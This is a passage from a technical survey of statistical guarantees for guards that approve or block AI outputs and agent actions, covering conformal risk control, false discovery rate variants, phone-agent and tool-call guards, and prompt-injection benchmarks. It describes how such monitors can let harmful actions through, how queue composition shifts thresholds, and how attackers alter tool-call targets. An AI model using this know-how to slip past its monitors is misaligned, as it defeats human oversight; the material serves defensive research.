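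Bai and Jin recommend the MDR for an operator with a fixed limit on total harm, and the SDR for one who wants to approve only low-risk cases. In one of their examples, a model ranks possible diagnoses, and the harm is the number of confirmatory tests a doctor orders before reaching the right diagnosis. With 20 possible diagnoses, 100 patients and α = 10%, the TDR limit allows 200 tests in total. If the guard approves the model's ranking for only ten patients, that is 20 tests each, enough to test for every diagnosis on the list. The SDR limit allows an average of two tests per approved patient. Bai and Jin prefer the SDR here because a hospital should rely on the model only where it is quicker than the usual examination.

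A fixed limit on total damage makes more sense when the damage from separate decisions adds up in one place. The paper also uses records of intensive care patients, where a model predicts how long each patient will stay and the hospital uses the predictions to plan its beds. If 50 patients await a prediction each day, the MDR limits the total squared error that enters the bed plan, and it matters less whether 10 or 40 predictions contributed to that error.

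The scale from 0 to 1 lets an operator count a missed collapsed lung as worse than a missing remark about an old scar. P-values don't extend easily to such scales, because they limit the probability of an event, while graded harm requires a limit on an average. An e-value limits an average, and the proof of the batch bound also works for a single item, so if the guard approves only when E is at least 1/α, the MDR is at most α.

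The true harm of the new item is unknown, so Bai and Jin compute the e-value for every possible harm between 0 and 1 and keep the smallest result. For the MDR, this reduces to a short rule. The guard approves the item if

$$\frac{1+\sum_i L_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i\le s_j\}}{n+1}\le\alpha ,$$

so it adds up the harm of the calibration items that look at least as safe, where the p-value counted the bad ones. Suppose a severe error counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.1, and that 4 severe and 30 minor errors lie at or below a draft's score. Their harm adds up to 7, and with 1,000 calibration drafts the left side is 8/1,001, or 0.8%. If every error counted as 1, it would be 35/1,001, or 3.5%.

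With a 1% target, the guard approves the draft on the graded scale and defers it on the yes-or-no scale. The approval on the graded scale depends on the operator's judgment that ten minor errors are as bad as one severe error. Under that judgment, a limit on average harm treats 100 approvals with 20 minor errors the same as 100 approvals with two severe ones. If no reduction in minor errors could make up for a severe error, severe errors need a separate limit.

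Approvals can also differ in value. Bai and Jin show that, with a large calibration set, the best score for the MDR ranks items by expected harm divided by value. The best score for the SDR subtracts α from the expected harm before dividing. Suppose α is 5%, item C has an expected harm of 6% and a value of 1, and item D has an expected harm of 15% and a value of 3. Under the MDR's fixed budget, the guard should approve D first, because D uses 5 points of harm per unit of value and C uses 6. Under the SDR's limit on the average, only the excess over 5% counts against the allowance. C then uses 1 point per unit of value and D uses 3.3, so the guard should approve C first. In Bai and Jin's tests on real data, the choice of ranking made little difference.

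They tested the framework on chest X-ray reports written by the vision-language model that Gui and colleagues had used. The harm was a weighted sum of missed and invented findings across 14 labels, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Of 600 cases, they used 100 to tune the uncertainty measures, 200 to train a model to predict the harm from 12 such measures, 100 for calibration and 200 as the queue. Averaged over 100 random runs, the realised harm stayed within the targets for both the MDR and the SDR. They also tried dividing the e-values by random numbers between 0 and 1, which keeps the SDR bound valid and lets the guard approve more, but this raised the yield only slightly on the radiology reports.

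A calibration set of 100 reports is small for graded harm. At a target of 5%, the calibration reports and the new report together may contribute harm of at most 5.05 (5% of 101). The formula reserves 1 of this for the new report, because it might do the greatest possible harm. This reserve takes up about a fifth of the allowance, even if typical reports do only a small fraction of the greatest possible harm. With 1,000 calibration reports, it takes up only about a fiftieth.

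### CORA, a guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A language model with an added scoring layer gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. The system executes actions that score at or below a calibrated cut-off and passes the rest to another model, which can abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or tell the agent to reconsider.

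Their formula sets the loss to 1 when an action is harmful and executed, and to 0 otherwise. They then choose the largest cut-off for which the expected loss is at most α, by the same calculation as above. This limits the joint error rate, which is a share of all proposed actions. But Feng and colleagues write that a user who sets α to 1% can ensure that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". That percentage is a share of only the actions the guard executes without asking.

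Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the guard executes 10 harmful ones, which is exactly what a 1% target allows. If the guard is permissive and executes 900 actions altogether, 1.1% of its autonomous actions are harmful, and the claim is nearly true. If it is strict and executes only 50, the figure is 20% and the claim is badly wrong, although a cautious user would probably feel safest with the strict guard.

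In one of their own tests, with 1,075 proposed actions and a 5% target, the guard executed 967 actions (89.95%). Of these, 26 were harmful, which is 2.42% of all proposed actions and 2.7% of executed ones. Both rates are well below the target.

The choice of denominator matters more on the harmful half of Phone-Harm, a benchmark created by Feng and colleagues. This half consists of 150 tasks that involve a risk, such as a payment or a pop-up with planted instructions. CORA executed 79.8% of the proposed actions. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all proposed actions and 5.34% of executed ones, so CORA would meet the 5% budget used in the other tests by the first measure but not by the second. Adding 150 harmless tasks lowered the two figures to 2.19% and 2.44%, with no change in the guard.

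The appendix to the paper defines both rates correctly, but some of the published results do not fit the definitions. The share of harmful actions among executed actions can never be lower than their share among all actions, because the numerator is the same and the denominator is no larger. Yet the main table shows a lower share among executed actions for three of the seven systems that Feng and colleagues compare with CORA. For an unguarded system based on GPT-5, the table lists 0.40% of all actions as harmful but only 0.34% of executed ones. I would not rely on small differences in that table until somebody has recomputed it.

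A comparison of two versions of the second model, with the same cut-off and number of actions as the earlier test, reports that 93.30% of actions were executed and 5.67% were both harmful and executed, which is above the 5% target. That is 36 more executed actions than in the earlier test and 35 more harmful ones. These figures may include actions that the second model released after the guard had stopped them. If so, nearly everything it released was harmful. The calibration covers only actions that pass the cut-off, so the limit does not apply to those that another model or a tired user approves afterwards.

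The proof also requires that the benchmark and the calibration data be exchangeable, and they are not. Feng and colleagues wrote the Phone-Harm tasks by hand and deliberately kept them separate from the data used to set the cut-off. The benchmark results are therefore evidence of how the guard performs on unfamiliar tasks, and the theorem neither predicts nor guarantees them.

### From single steps to whole episodes

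A user who asks an agent to book a flight cares less about the error rate per tap than about whether anything goes wrong before the booking is complete. A limit for each step implies a limit for the whole episode, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For an episode of up to H steps,

$$P(\text{at least one harmful action executed})\le\sum_{t=1}^{H}P(\text{step } t \text{ harmful and executed})\le H\alpha .$$

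With a 1% joint error rate per step and 20 steps per episode, up to 20% of episodes could contain a harmful action. The share would be 18% if the steps were independent, and 1% if every step in an episode were harmful whenever one was.

To limit harmful episodes to a fraction δ, the operator can set the limit for each step to δ/H, where H is the number of steps per episode. With a 5% limit on harmful episodes and 20 steps per episode, the limit is 0.25% per step. At that limit, a guard needs at least 399 calibration actions before it can approve anything. With 200 steps per episode, it needs at least 3,999.

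Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a version of this result that limits the miss rate instead of the joint error rate. If the guard lets through at most a fraction δ/H of harmful actions, the share of unsafe episodes is at most δ, however often the agent proposes something harmful. But the calibration set must contain 399 harmful actions, whereas the joint version needs 399 actions of any kind. If 1% of recorded actions are harmful, an operator would have to label about 40,000 to find that many.

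Ray also describes a way to avoid dividing the budget. The operator treats each recorded episode as one calibration item and counts it as bad at a given cut-off if the guard would have let through at least one harmful action. The calculation for single items then applies to episodes, and a 5% limit needs at least 19 of them. At 20 steps each, this is 380 actions to label, hardly fewer than the 399 needed with a divided budget. But an episode with ten harmful actions counts only once, so the guard can use a looser cut-off when harmful actions cluster in the same episodes. Calibrating on episodes also suits the data better, because actions within an episode depend on each other and are not individually exchangeable.

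However, recorded episodes do not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically as long as nobody intervenes, so no amount of data from unguarded episodes can distinguish them. When the guard blocks the first action, one system stops and the other proposes a new harmful action.

Ray ran an agent on 389 paired tasks, with and without a guard, and exposed it to planted instructions meant to take it over. With a small language model as the judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard as proof that blocking changes what the agent does later, although ordinary variation between runs may account for some of them. The practical lesson is to record calibration episodes with a guard already in place,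 and again after a large change to the cut-off.

Ray's attempt to calibrate 23 language-model judges shows that a dataset can be too small even for guarantees about single decisions. The judges scored 132 short instructions, 35 of them malicious, and Ray repeatedly used one half for calibration and the other for testing. With a 5% limit on the miss rate, the calibrated guard blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used. Even a perfect judge would have led to this result, because half of 35 malicious instructions is 17 or 18, and the lowest miss rate that 18 examples can certify is 1/19, or 5.3%. At a 10% limit, the judge based on Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

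### Why no guard can vouch for every item

A radiologist may want a promise for each scan, whatever it shows, that the chance of releasing a bad draft for such a scan is at most 5%. In symbols, with X for everything the guard knows about the item, the promise would be

$$P(\text{bad and approved}\mid X=x)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } x .$$

Without assumptions about the data, no useful guard can provide this guarantee. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite the corresponding result for prediction intervals, which give a range for an unknown number. An interval that contains the number with the promised probability for every possible x cannot always have a finite length. They credit this result to Vovk and colleagues (2005) and Barber and colleagues (2021).

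A similar argument works for approvals. Suppose one scan in a million is of a certain kind. A calibration set of 1,000 drafts has a 99.9% chance of containing none for such scans. Now compare two hospitals that are identical except that drafts for these scans are always good in one and always bad in the other. Where they are always bad, the guard can approve them at most 5% of the time under the promise. But in 99.9% of cases the calibration data do not distinguish the two hospitals. The guard can therefore approve these drafts at most about 5.1% of the time in the other hospital too, even though they are all good there.

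If X includes the full image, almost no two scans are alike, so every scan belongs to a group this rare. For almost every draft, the guard's chance of approving it could then be no higher than 5%, however good the draft was. A guard that ignored the scans and approved one draft in 20 at random would also satisfy the promise.

The argument fails when X can take only a few values. A hospital with three scanners, for example, can collect a separate calibration set for each and limit the error rate scanner by scanner. The argument also fails if the operator assumes that similar scans have similar risks, because the calibration drafts then carry information about new scans. Many risk models depend on this assumption, and their estimates for individual patients can be very useful. But the guarantee then holds only as far as the assumption does, and it would fail for a rare kind of scan on which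 the model is confidently wrong.

### Promises for the approved items

A more modest guarantee is possible for each approved item, averaged over the occasions on which the guard approves it. Jin and Ren develop this for prediction sets, which list the plausible values of an unknown outcome. An ordinary conformal prediction set misses the truth for at most a fraction α of all incoming items, but the error rate can be much higher among items that somebody picks out afterwards. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery dataset from earlier work by Jin and Candès, in which the sets were built to miss at most 1% of the time. More than 30% of the sets that contained only the value "active" were wrong. If about 3% of compounds get such a set, errors on 1% of all compounds are enough to produce that rate.

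They ask for the probability to hold given the selection,

$$P(\text{true outcome of } j \text{ in its prediction set}\mid j \text{ selected})\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The difficulty is that a selected item no longer resembles an ordinary calibration item. An approved draft, for example, has an unusually low risk score. Jin and Ren therefore compare it only with calibration items that would have been selected in its place:

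1. Take a selected item j and one calibration item, and swap them, so that the calibration item is in the queue and item j is in the calibration set.
2. Run the selection rule again. If it selects the calibration item, put that item in the reference set.
3. Repeat this for every calibration item, and build the prediction set for j from the reference set alone.

The label of item j is unknown, so when the selection rule uses labels, the procedure has to try each possible label. The procedure works for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration items, including the Benjamini–Hochberg rule with conformal p-values. The condition can also be narrower, for instance that the rule selected item j and exactly 119 others.

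With this method, the hospital could attach a note to each draft the guard approves, such as "wrong on at most two of 14 findings". These notes would be true at least 90% of the time on average. If the radiologist then picked out only the drafts marked "no wrong findings", the 90% guarantee would not apply to those notes, because that would be another selection.

Prediction sets can keep such a promise because they can always get larger. If the data are poor, the note can read "wrong on at most 14 findings", which is true but uninformative. An approval can't be weakened in this way. As with the pFDR, if a stream contains only bad drafts, no guard can limit the probability that an approved item is bad.

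An operator who has labelled data from the stream can still check whether this probability is low for a particular cut-off. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, call it the selected risk and write it as a ratio, with A equal to 1 for an approval:

$$R_{\mathrm{sel}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[AL]}{\mathbb{E}[A]} .$$

They note that conformal risk control does not limit this ratio, which is also why CORA's formula differs from its text. To avoid dividing by an uncertain number, they estimate the average of A(L − α), which is zero or negative exactly when the ratio is at most α. At α = 5%, each bad approval contributes 0.95 and each good one −0.05. Guard A's total is 10 × 0.95 − 490 × 0.05 = −15, so it meets the limit on these items. Guard B's total is 10 × 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 9, so it exceeds the limit.

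A confidence bound on this average gives a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of labelled items. The simplest case is a single cut-off fixed beforehand. If 600 labelled drafts fall below it and at most 20 of them (3.3%) are bad, a standard binomial calculation certifies with 95% confidence that at most 5% of future approvals will be bad. Yu and Liu extend this to choosing among many cut-offs. Their procedure also certifies a minimum approval rate, and it reports failure if no cut-off meets both conditions. It would normally report failure on a stream of only bad items.

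The result applies to the one cut-off the hospital will use, so it also protects against an unlucky calibration set. But it assumes independent items, which is stricter than exchangeability, and it requires a margin below the target. In simulations with 1,000 calibration items, Bai and Jin's method, which limits only an average, approved far more items than older methods with high-probability bounds. Yu and Liu's bounds were tighter than those of one such older method in several image-recognition tests, but a simpler method did better on one dataset.

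### Choosing a denominator

The guarantees differ mainly in what they divide the errors by, and that determines which kinds of failure they leave open.

| Guarantee | Denominator | What it still permits | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate (MDR) at most α | All incoming items | Few approvals, most of them wrong | Single decisions with a fixed budget for harm |
| Total harm (TDR) at most αm | None; it is a total for m items | All the harm in a handful of approvals | Planning for damage that adds up, such as errors in a bed plan |
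| Miss rate at most t | Bad items only | A high wrong share when bad items are common | Streams in which the share of bad items is unknown or changes |
| Expected wrong share (SDR) at most α | Approvals in each batch, then averaged over batches | Single batches far above α | Queues of similar items with similar costs of error |
| Selected risk at most α, with probability 1 − δ | All approvals at one cut-off, pooled | High risk for some kinds of item | A fixed cut-off in long use, with many labelled items |
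| Unsafe episodes at most δ | Whole episodes | Many harmful actions in one bad episode | Agents that carry out tasks in many steps |
| Coverage given selection at least 1 − α | Occasions on which the rule selects the item | Prediction sets too wide to be useful | Notes on the uncertainty of approved items |
| Risk at most α for every x | Items with identical features | Almost no approvals, unless the operator makes assumptions | A few large groups, each with its own calibration set |

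## How the rest of the queue affects an item

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule sets its cut-off using the whole queue, so it can approve an item in one queue and defer the same item in another. A guard with a fixed cut-off would make the same decision on that item in both queues.

### One item in three queues

In the ten-item queue used earlier, with a 10% target, the guard approved items 1 to 5 and deferred item 6, whose p-value was 0.08. Suppose fifteen clearly safe items, each with a p-value of 0.01, join the queue before the guard decides. Item 6 now has the 21st lowest p-value of 25, so its limit αk/m is 0.1 × 21/25, or 0.084. Its p-value is below that limit, so the guard approves it. The next item has a p-value of 0.12, which is above its limit of 0.088, so the guard still defers it.

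Other items in the queue can also make an item harder to approve. If ten items with p-values of 0.30 join the original ten instead, the limit for k = 5 falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Items 4 and 5, with p-values of 0.03, are now above that limit, and the largest k that still works is 2.

| Queue | Items | Limit at the chosen k | Approved in total | Approved from the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
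| Original ten | 10 | 0.050 | 5 | Items 1 to 5 |
| With fifteen clearly safe items | 25 | 0.084 | 21 | Items 1 to 6 |
| With ten risky-looking items | 20 | 0.010 | 2 | Items 1 and 2 |

The bound still holds after the fifteen additions. Good items add nothing to the sum in the e-value proof, so if all fifteen additions are good and do not depend on the scores of the other ten items, the expected wrong share is at most 10% × 10/25, or 4%. Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* gives the classical counterpart. When the true nulls have independent p-values, the expected wrong share is the target times the fraction of hypotheses that are true nulls, so each added real effect lowers it.

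But more bad items get through. Suppose three of the original ten are bad. With 29 bad calibration items, a bad item has a 5 in 30 chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 and an 8 in 30 chance of one at or below 0.084. If we treat these cut-offs as fixed, the expected number of wrong approvals rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The share of wrong approvals falls from 10% to about 4% only because there are now 21 approvals instead of five. Among the six approvals from the original ten, the share is 13%.

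The owner of those ten items has reason to object, because someone else's safe items have loosened the check on theirs. Anyone who controls part of a queue can influence the threshold for the rest.

The other items in the queue are sometimes evidence about whether an item is good. If all 25 items come from one source, many low p-values suggest that good items are common there, which makes a p-value of 0.08 more reassuring. But if 15 of the items are formatting changes and the other 10 are changes to a live database, low p-values among the formatting changes are not evidence about the database changes.

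### Dropping approvals after the fact

Suppose the operator sets the fifteen safe items aside after the run, because nobody had doubted them, and reports the other six approvals with a 10% bound. The bound does not cover those six as a separate batch. In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, Goeman and Solari (2012) credit Finner and Roters (2001) with showing that a subset of the rejected hypotheses can have a false discovery rate above the prespecified level. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) calls this a way to "cheat with FDR", intentionally or not.

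Dropping good approvals from a batch raises the share of wrong ones, because the total falls while the number of wrong approvals stays the same. A promise of no wrong approvals still holds for any part of the batch, since any part of an error-free batch is also error-free. Goeman and Solari call this stricter promise flexible in this limited sense.

People drop approvals for innocent reasons too. A ward may look only at the approved reports of patients due to go home, or a manager only at the approved changes to one program. If the operator knows the filter in advance, the guard can take it into account. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) presents Focused BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule that estimates what share of the approvals left after filtering are wrong and sets the cut-off accordingly. The filter can be software whose workings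 nobody can inspect, but the proof places conditions on how it behaves and how the p-values depend on each other.

*The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* replaces the single approved set with a collection of sets, and the bound applies to whichever one the user picks after seeing the results. The paper's example is brain imaging, where each small volume of the brain is a separate test and the findings form clusters. Researchers interpret the clusters, so a bound on all findings together is of little use to them. With the new method, they can claim the bound for any cluster in the collection, but not for other clusters.

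### The last item approved

Item 6 also shows that the last approval can be much more likely to be wrong than the average approval. In the 25-item queue, the rule's cautious estimate of the share of wrong approvals is 25 × 0.08/21, or 9.5%. Raising the cut-off from 0.03 to 0.08 adds only item 6. If three of the original ten are bad, we would expect 0.5 bad items with p-values in that range. Since item 6 is the only item there, by this rough estimate it is as likely to be bad as good.

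The local false discovery rate expresses this marginal risk. It is the probability that an item is bad, given its p-value:

$$\mathrm{lfdr}(t)=P(\text{bad}\mid p=t)=\frac{\pi_0}{f(t)} .$$

Here π₀ is the fraction of items that are bad, and f is the density of all p-values. The second equality assumes that the p-values of bad items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The local rate depends only on the p-value, so items with the same p-value get the same rate even if they differ in other ways.

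In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) used simulations to compare the average share of false discoveries with the chance that the last discovery, the one that only just passed, is false. They ran 100,000 simulations of 64 independent tests, each with a 75% chance of having no real effect. With a target of 20%, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule had an average false share of 15%, as the theory predicts, but its last discovery was false more than half of the time. They also reproduced the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper, and in some of those settings the last discovery was false more than 30% of the time at a 5% target.

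A better risk score can widen the gap between the average risk of the approved drafts and the risk of the riskiest one. The hospital's queue has 200 drafts, 20 of them bad. In the earlier example, the guard approved about 114 good drafts and 6 bad ones. If the scores of good and bad drafts follow two normal curves of equal width, the riskiest approved draft has a 9% chance of being bad. If a much better score put the curves three standard deviations apart, the guard could approve practically all the good drafts at an average risk of 5% and still have part of its error allowance left. It could use up the rest only by approving drafts that are very probably bad.

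The table shows where the guard could stop with the better score. The last column gives the net benefit, measured in good approvals, if one wrong approval cancels out the benefit of 19 good ones.

| Stopping point | Good drafts approved | Bad drafts approved | Wrong share | Risk of the last draft | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5% | 180 | 9.5 | 5% | 89% | 0 |
| Last draft at 50% | 178 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 50% | 94 |
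| Last draft at 5% | 161 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 5% | 146 |

Going from the second row to the first adds two good drafts and five bad ones. If one error cancels 19 correct approvals, the batch with an average of 5% is worth no more than approving nothing. Soloff and colleagues show more generally that if one error cancels ω correct approvals, the operator should approve an item only when its local rate is at most 1/(1 + ω), which is 5% for ω = 19. A batch whose average wrong share equals that limit only breaks even. An operator who accepts an average of 10% must therefore be willing to approve individual items with a risk well above 10%.

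One could run the usual rule with a lower target, but the right target depends on how well the score works. It is far below the tolerable risk per item if the score is very good and closer to it if the score is weak. Soloff and colleagues propose a rule that aims at the margin directly. With the p-values in ascending order, it approves the first k items, where k minimises

$$m\,p_{(k)}-\ell k .$$

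The first term is the cautious estimate of the number of wrong approvals, and the second is an allowance of ℓ for each approval. (With k = 0, the expression is zero.) The usual rule accepts the largest batch whose total allowance covers its estimated errors, so allowance left over from very safe items can cover a risky one. This rule approves a further group of items only if the group's own allowance covers the estimated errors it adds. It is called the support line rule because, on a plot of the sorted p-values, a straight line with slope ℓ/m touches the points from below at the chosen k.

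With ℓ = 10%, the support line rule approves items 1 to 5 in the original queue, as before. In the queue of 25, it approves the fifteen safe items but only items 1 and 2 from the original queue. To include items 3, 4 and 5, it would have to raise the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.03, which would add 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 estimated errors but only 0.3 to the allowance. So whether the new rule approves an item also depends on the rest of the queue, but here the safe items make the rule stricter, because the estimate counts them as possibly bad.

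Under the theorem, the last approval is wrong with probability π₀ℓ, where a batch without approvals counts as no error. This result requires independent p-values. The claim that the last approval is the riskiest also requires that smaller p-values always mean lower risk. Conformal p-values share a calibration set, so they are not independent. In the simulations with correlated tests, the risk of the last approval exceeded the limit, and Soloff and colleagues leave extensions to dependent tests for later work. The theorem also limits only an average over batches. In one of their examples with a limit of 20%, large-sample theory implies that in about 95% of batches, the local rate at the cut-off is below 24% with 1,000 tests per batch and below 21% with 64,000.

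### Groups within a batch

In the MMLU tests, questions on machine learning had a higher wrong share than the queue as a whole. The gap can be far larger for a small group, as in this invented batch of approved actions from coding agents, where 5% of the approvals are wrong overall:

| Type of action | Approved | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to documentation | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Changes to application code | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
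| Changes to database settings | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Whole batch | 200 | 10 | 5% |

If a group makes up a fraction g of the approvals, the share of its approvals that are wrong can be as high as the share for the whole batch divided by g. The database changes are 5% of the approvals here, so all ten of them could be wrong while only 5% of the batch's approvals are wrong. The same is true of a customer who submits one item in 20, or of a tool that agents rarely use. The people affected by errors in the small group may never see the rest of the batch.

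Jin and Candès mention work by Rava and colleagues (2021) that controls the false discovery rate for subgroups in classification. Most such methods require the operator to name the groups before looking at the results, so their bounds do not cover a group that the operator singles out only after spotting a run of errors in it.

### Cut-offs by role in tool calls

The groups can also be parts of a single action. To send an email, an agent issues a tool call, which is a structured instruction to outside software with separate fields for the recipient and the text. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts such fields by role. "Target" fields determine where an action goes, "credential" fields hold passwords or keys, and "content" fields hold material such as the body of an email. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the content of an email, but it should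 not determine the recipient. The paper counts a field as violated if untrusted text has changed it against the user's intent.

The guard uses conformal risk control to set a cut-off for each role, then scores every field and compares the score with its role's cut-off. This limits the joint error rate within each role, which is the share of all the role's fields that are both violated and allowed.

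A single limit for all fields together leaves the rare roles exposed for the same reason as in the batch above. With p for the fraction of fields that have role r and V for the joint error rate,

$$V_{\text{all}}=\sum_r p_rV_r\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_r\le\frac{\alpha}{p_r}.$$

Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the tests, so an overall error limit of 1% permits errors in about 8% of the target fields. Rahman and colleagues also prove that a controller given only the average error per call cannot do better, because it cannot distinguish errors on targets from errors on content. To guarantee 1% for targets, it has to hold the overall rate to 0.12%, even if no errors ever fall on targets.

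The tests used recorded runs of agents based on six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, a single 10% limit for all fields let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while separate limits let through none. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the overall rate with the 10% limit was only 2.9%, but the guard allowed every target field that an attacker had tried to change.

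These two comparisons favour separate cut-offs too strongly, because the listed limit for target fields was 1%, not 10%. A fairer test calibrated every method to 1% for targets. The test included several single cut-offs, some of which gave more weight to risky or rare roles. Each one either exceeded the limit, with violations in up to 21.2% of target fields, or let the agent complete few of its tasks, as few as 0.4% with one of the models. Separate cut-offs kept violations between 0% and 0.3% and let agents complete 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks. These figures overstate how well detection would work, because the risk score had access to the attacker's text, which also defined the labels.

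The table below shows results averaged over the six models, using a score that an operator could compute in practice. The first two rows of results are for a guard that rejects any call with a flagged field. The last row covers fields that the guard stops or changes unnecessarily.

| | No guard | One limit for all fields | A limit for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that altered a high-risk field | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
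| Tasks completed | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Harmless fields blocked or changed | 0.0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |

The loss is smaller if the guard replaces a flagged value with a trusted one instead of rejecting the call. Agents then completed 25.2% of tasks with a limit for each role and 35.0% with a single limit. Again, part of the difference comes from the stricter limit for targets. The researchers estimated these completion rates from recordings without running the agents again, so they do not know how an agent would have adapted after a block. Attackers had also tampered with 85% to 94% of the target fields, far more than one would expect in ordinary use, which raises the joint error rates.

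The main obstacle was a lack of data for rare roles, because the usual minimum of 1/(n + 1) now applies to each role separately. Depending on the model, calibration used 145 to 531 target fields, which is enough for a 1% limit. With only 145, though, the guard's cut-off must let through none of the violated calibration fields, which helps explain the low completion rates. Credential fields numbered at most 22, and some models and splits had none. The lowest possible limit for credentials, averaged over splits, ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% between models.

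Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands under a common 1% limit. This brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because if credentials were one in 20 of the pooled fields, the limit would allow errors in up to 20% of them. The tests found no errors in credential fields, but the researchers describe this as an observation, not a guarantee. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 error-free credential fields, and there were only about 91 credential fields across all six models.

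### When to combine queues

Whether two groups belong in one queue depends on whether items with the same score are equally risky in both groups. Suppose 100 items score close to the cut-off. Ninety are formatting changes, of which 3 are bad, and ten are database changes, of which 7 are bad. The combined risk at that score is 10%, but the risk is about 3% for formatting changes and 70% for database changes. Combining them makes the guard too strict with formatting changes and much too lenient with database changes. If both groups had a risk of 10% at that score, the operator could combine them without this problem and would have more calibration data for a common cut-off.

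Separation does not always reduce the number of approvals. In the first example of this section, the ten original items and the fifteen safe ones yield 20 approvals as separate queues and 21 together. With the ten risky-looking items, separate queues yield five approvals and a combined queue only two. (These counts leave the p-values unchanged, as if each group had a calibration set that produced the same ones.)

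A group's own calibration set is usually small. Suppose a children's ward supplies 2% of the hospital's drafts, or 20 of the 1,000 calibration drafts and 4 of the 200 in the queue. With a 5% target and full-set p-values, the guard approves all four drafts if each looks safer than every bad calibration draft from that ward, and otherwise approves none. If 10% of drafts are bad, about 12% of calibration sets of 20 contain no bad draft, and the guard then approves everything from the ward regardless of score.

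Limiting the expected share of wrong approvals in each group does not guarantee the same limit for the whole batch. Suppose group A has 100 approvals with 20 errors on half of mornings, and a single correct approval on the others. Group B always has 10 approvals with one error. Each group averages 10% wrong, but the combined share is 21/110 on half of mornings and 1/11 on the others, which averages about 14%. If each group made up the same fraction of the approvals every morning, the combined average would also be 10%. An operator who needs both limits to hold has to check the combined batch as well.

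Guaranteeing that all groups meet their limits at the same time takes still more data. Rahman and colleagues divide the permitted chance of failure among the groups. With five groups and 95% confidence overall, each group's guarantee may fail with a probability of only 1%. A 1% error limit then requires about 460 calibration items per group, even with no errors among them, compared with about 300 for one group alone.

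## Successive queues and changing data

When a guard decides one queue a day for a month, the batch bound limits the average of the daily wrong shares but not the pooled wrong share. The pooled wrong share is the month's wrong approvals divided by all of its approvals.

### Daily averages and monthly totals

Suppose ten successive queues contain only bad items. The guard uses bad-only p-values with a 10% target and a fresh calibration set each day, so the days are independent (a shared set would tie their errors together). Each day it has a 10% chance of approving anything, so the expected daily share is 10%, exactly on target. But the pooled share is 100% as soon as the guard has approved anything on any of the ten days. The chance of that is

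$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%,$$

so the expected pooled share is 65%. After a year of such queues it would be practically 100%.

With V wrong approvals among R approvals on a typical day, the pooled share over a long period approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[V]}{\mathbb{E}[R]}=\mathbb{E}[\text{daily wrong share}]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{daily wrong share},\,R)}{\mathbb{E}[R]} .$$

Statisticians call the left side the marginal false discovery rate (mFDR). It equals the daily average if the number of approvals is unrelated to the share of them that are wrong. The two figures are also close when each day has many approvals from a similar mix of items, because V/R then stays near its usual value. If the hospital approves 120 drafts a day, give or take 12, and the daily wrong share varies by 2 percentage points, the figures differ by at most 0.2 points.

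Large queues don't bring the pooled share of wrong approvals close to the daily average if the mix changes from day to day. Suppose the scanner spoils every draft on one morning in ten, and the guard approves something on half of those mornings. The daily average is 5%. If the guard approves 150 drafts on each failed morning when it approves any, and 120 on each normal morning, the pooled share is 6.5%. If it approves four instead of 150, the pooled share is 0.2%.

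### Spending an error budget over time

Online procedures control the error over a whole stream of items instead of starting afresh with each queue. The guard chooses a cut-off αⱼ for item j before it sees the item's p-value, and approves the item if the p-value is at or below the cut-off. The cut-off is also the price of the decision, because it limits the chance that the item is bad and gets through. A simple rule is to keep the total spent within a budget that grows with the number of approvals so far, R(t):

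$$\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_j\ \le\ \alpha\cdot\max(R(t),1).$$

Suppose each item's chance of being a wrong approval, given everything that came before, is at most αⱼ. Then the expected number of wrong approvals is at most the expected sum of the αⱼ. That is at most α times the expected number of approvals, counting zero approvals as one, so the rule limits the pooled share of wrong approvals in the long run.

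With a 10% target, the guard starts with a budget of 0.10, which lasts ten items at 0.01 per item. The first approval adds nothing under this rule, and each later one adds 0.10. If the guard approves three of the first ten items, it has 0.20 left and can decide 20 more. If it approves none, it has to defer everything from then on, so practical rules use less and less of the budget per item during a long run of deferrals.

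In a stream with only bad items, the guard can use no more than its starting budget of 0.10 before its first approval, so the chance that it ever approves anything is at most 10%. Under the daily procedure, the chance was 65% within ten days. However, a bad stretch can leave too little budget for the good items that follow. With 1,000 calibration items, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and a cut-off below that approves nothing, so the starting budget covers at most 100 decisions that could end in approval.

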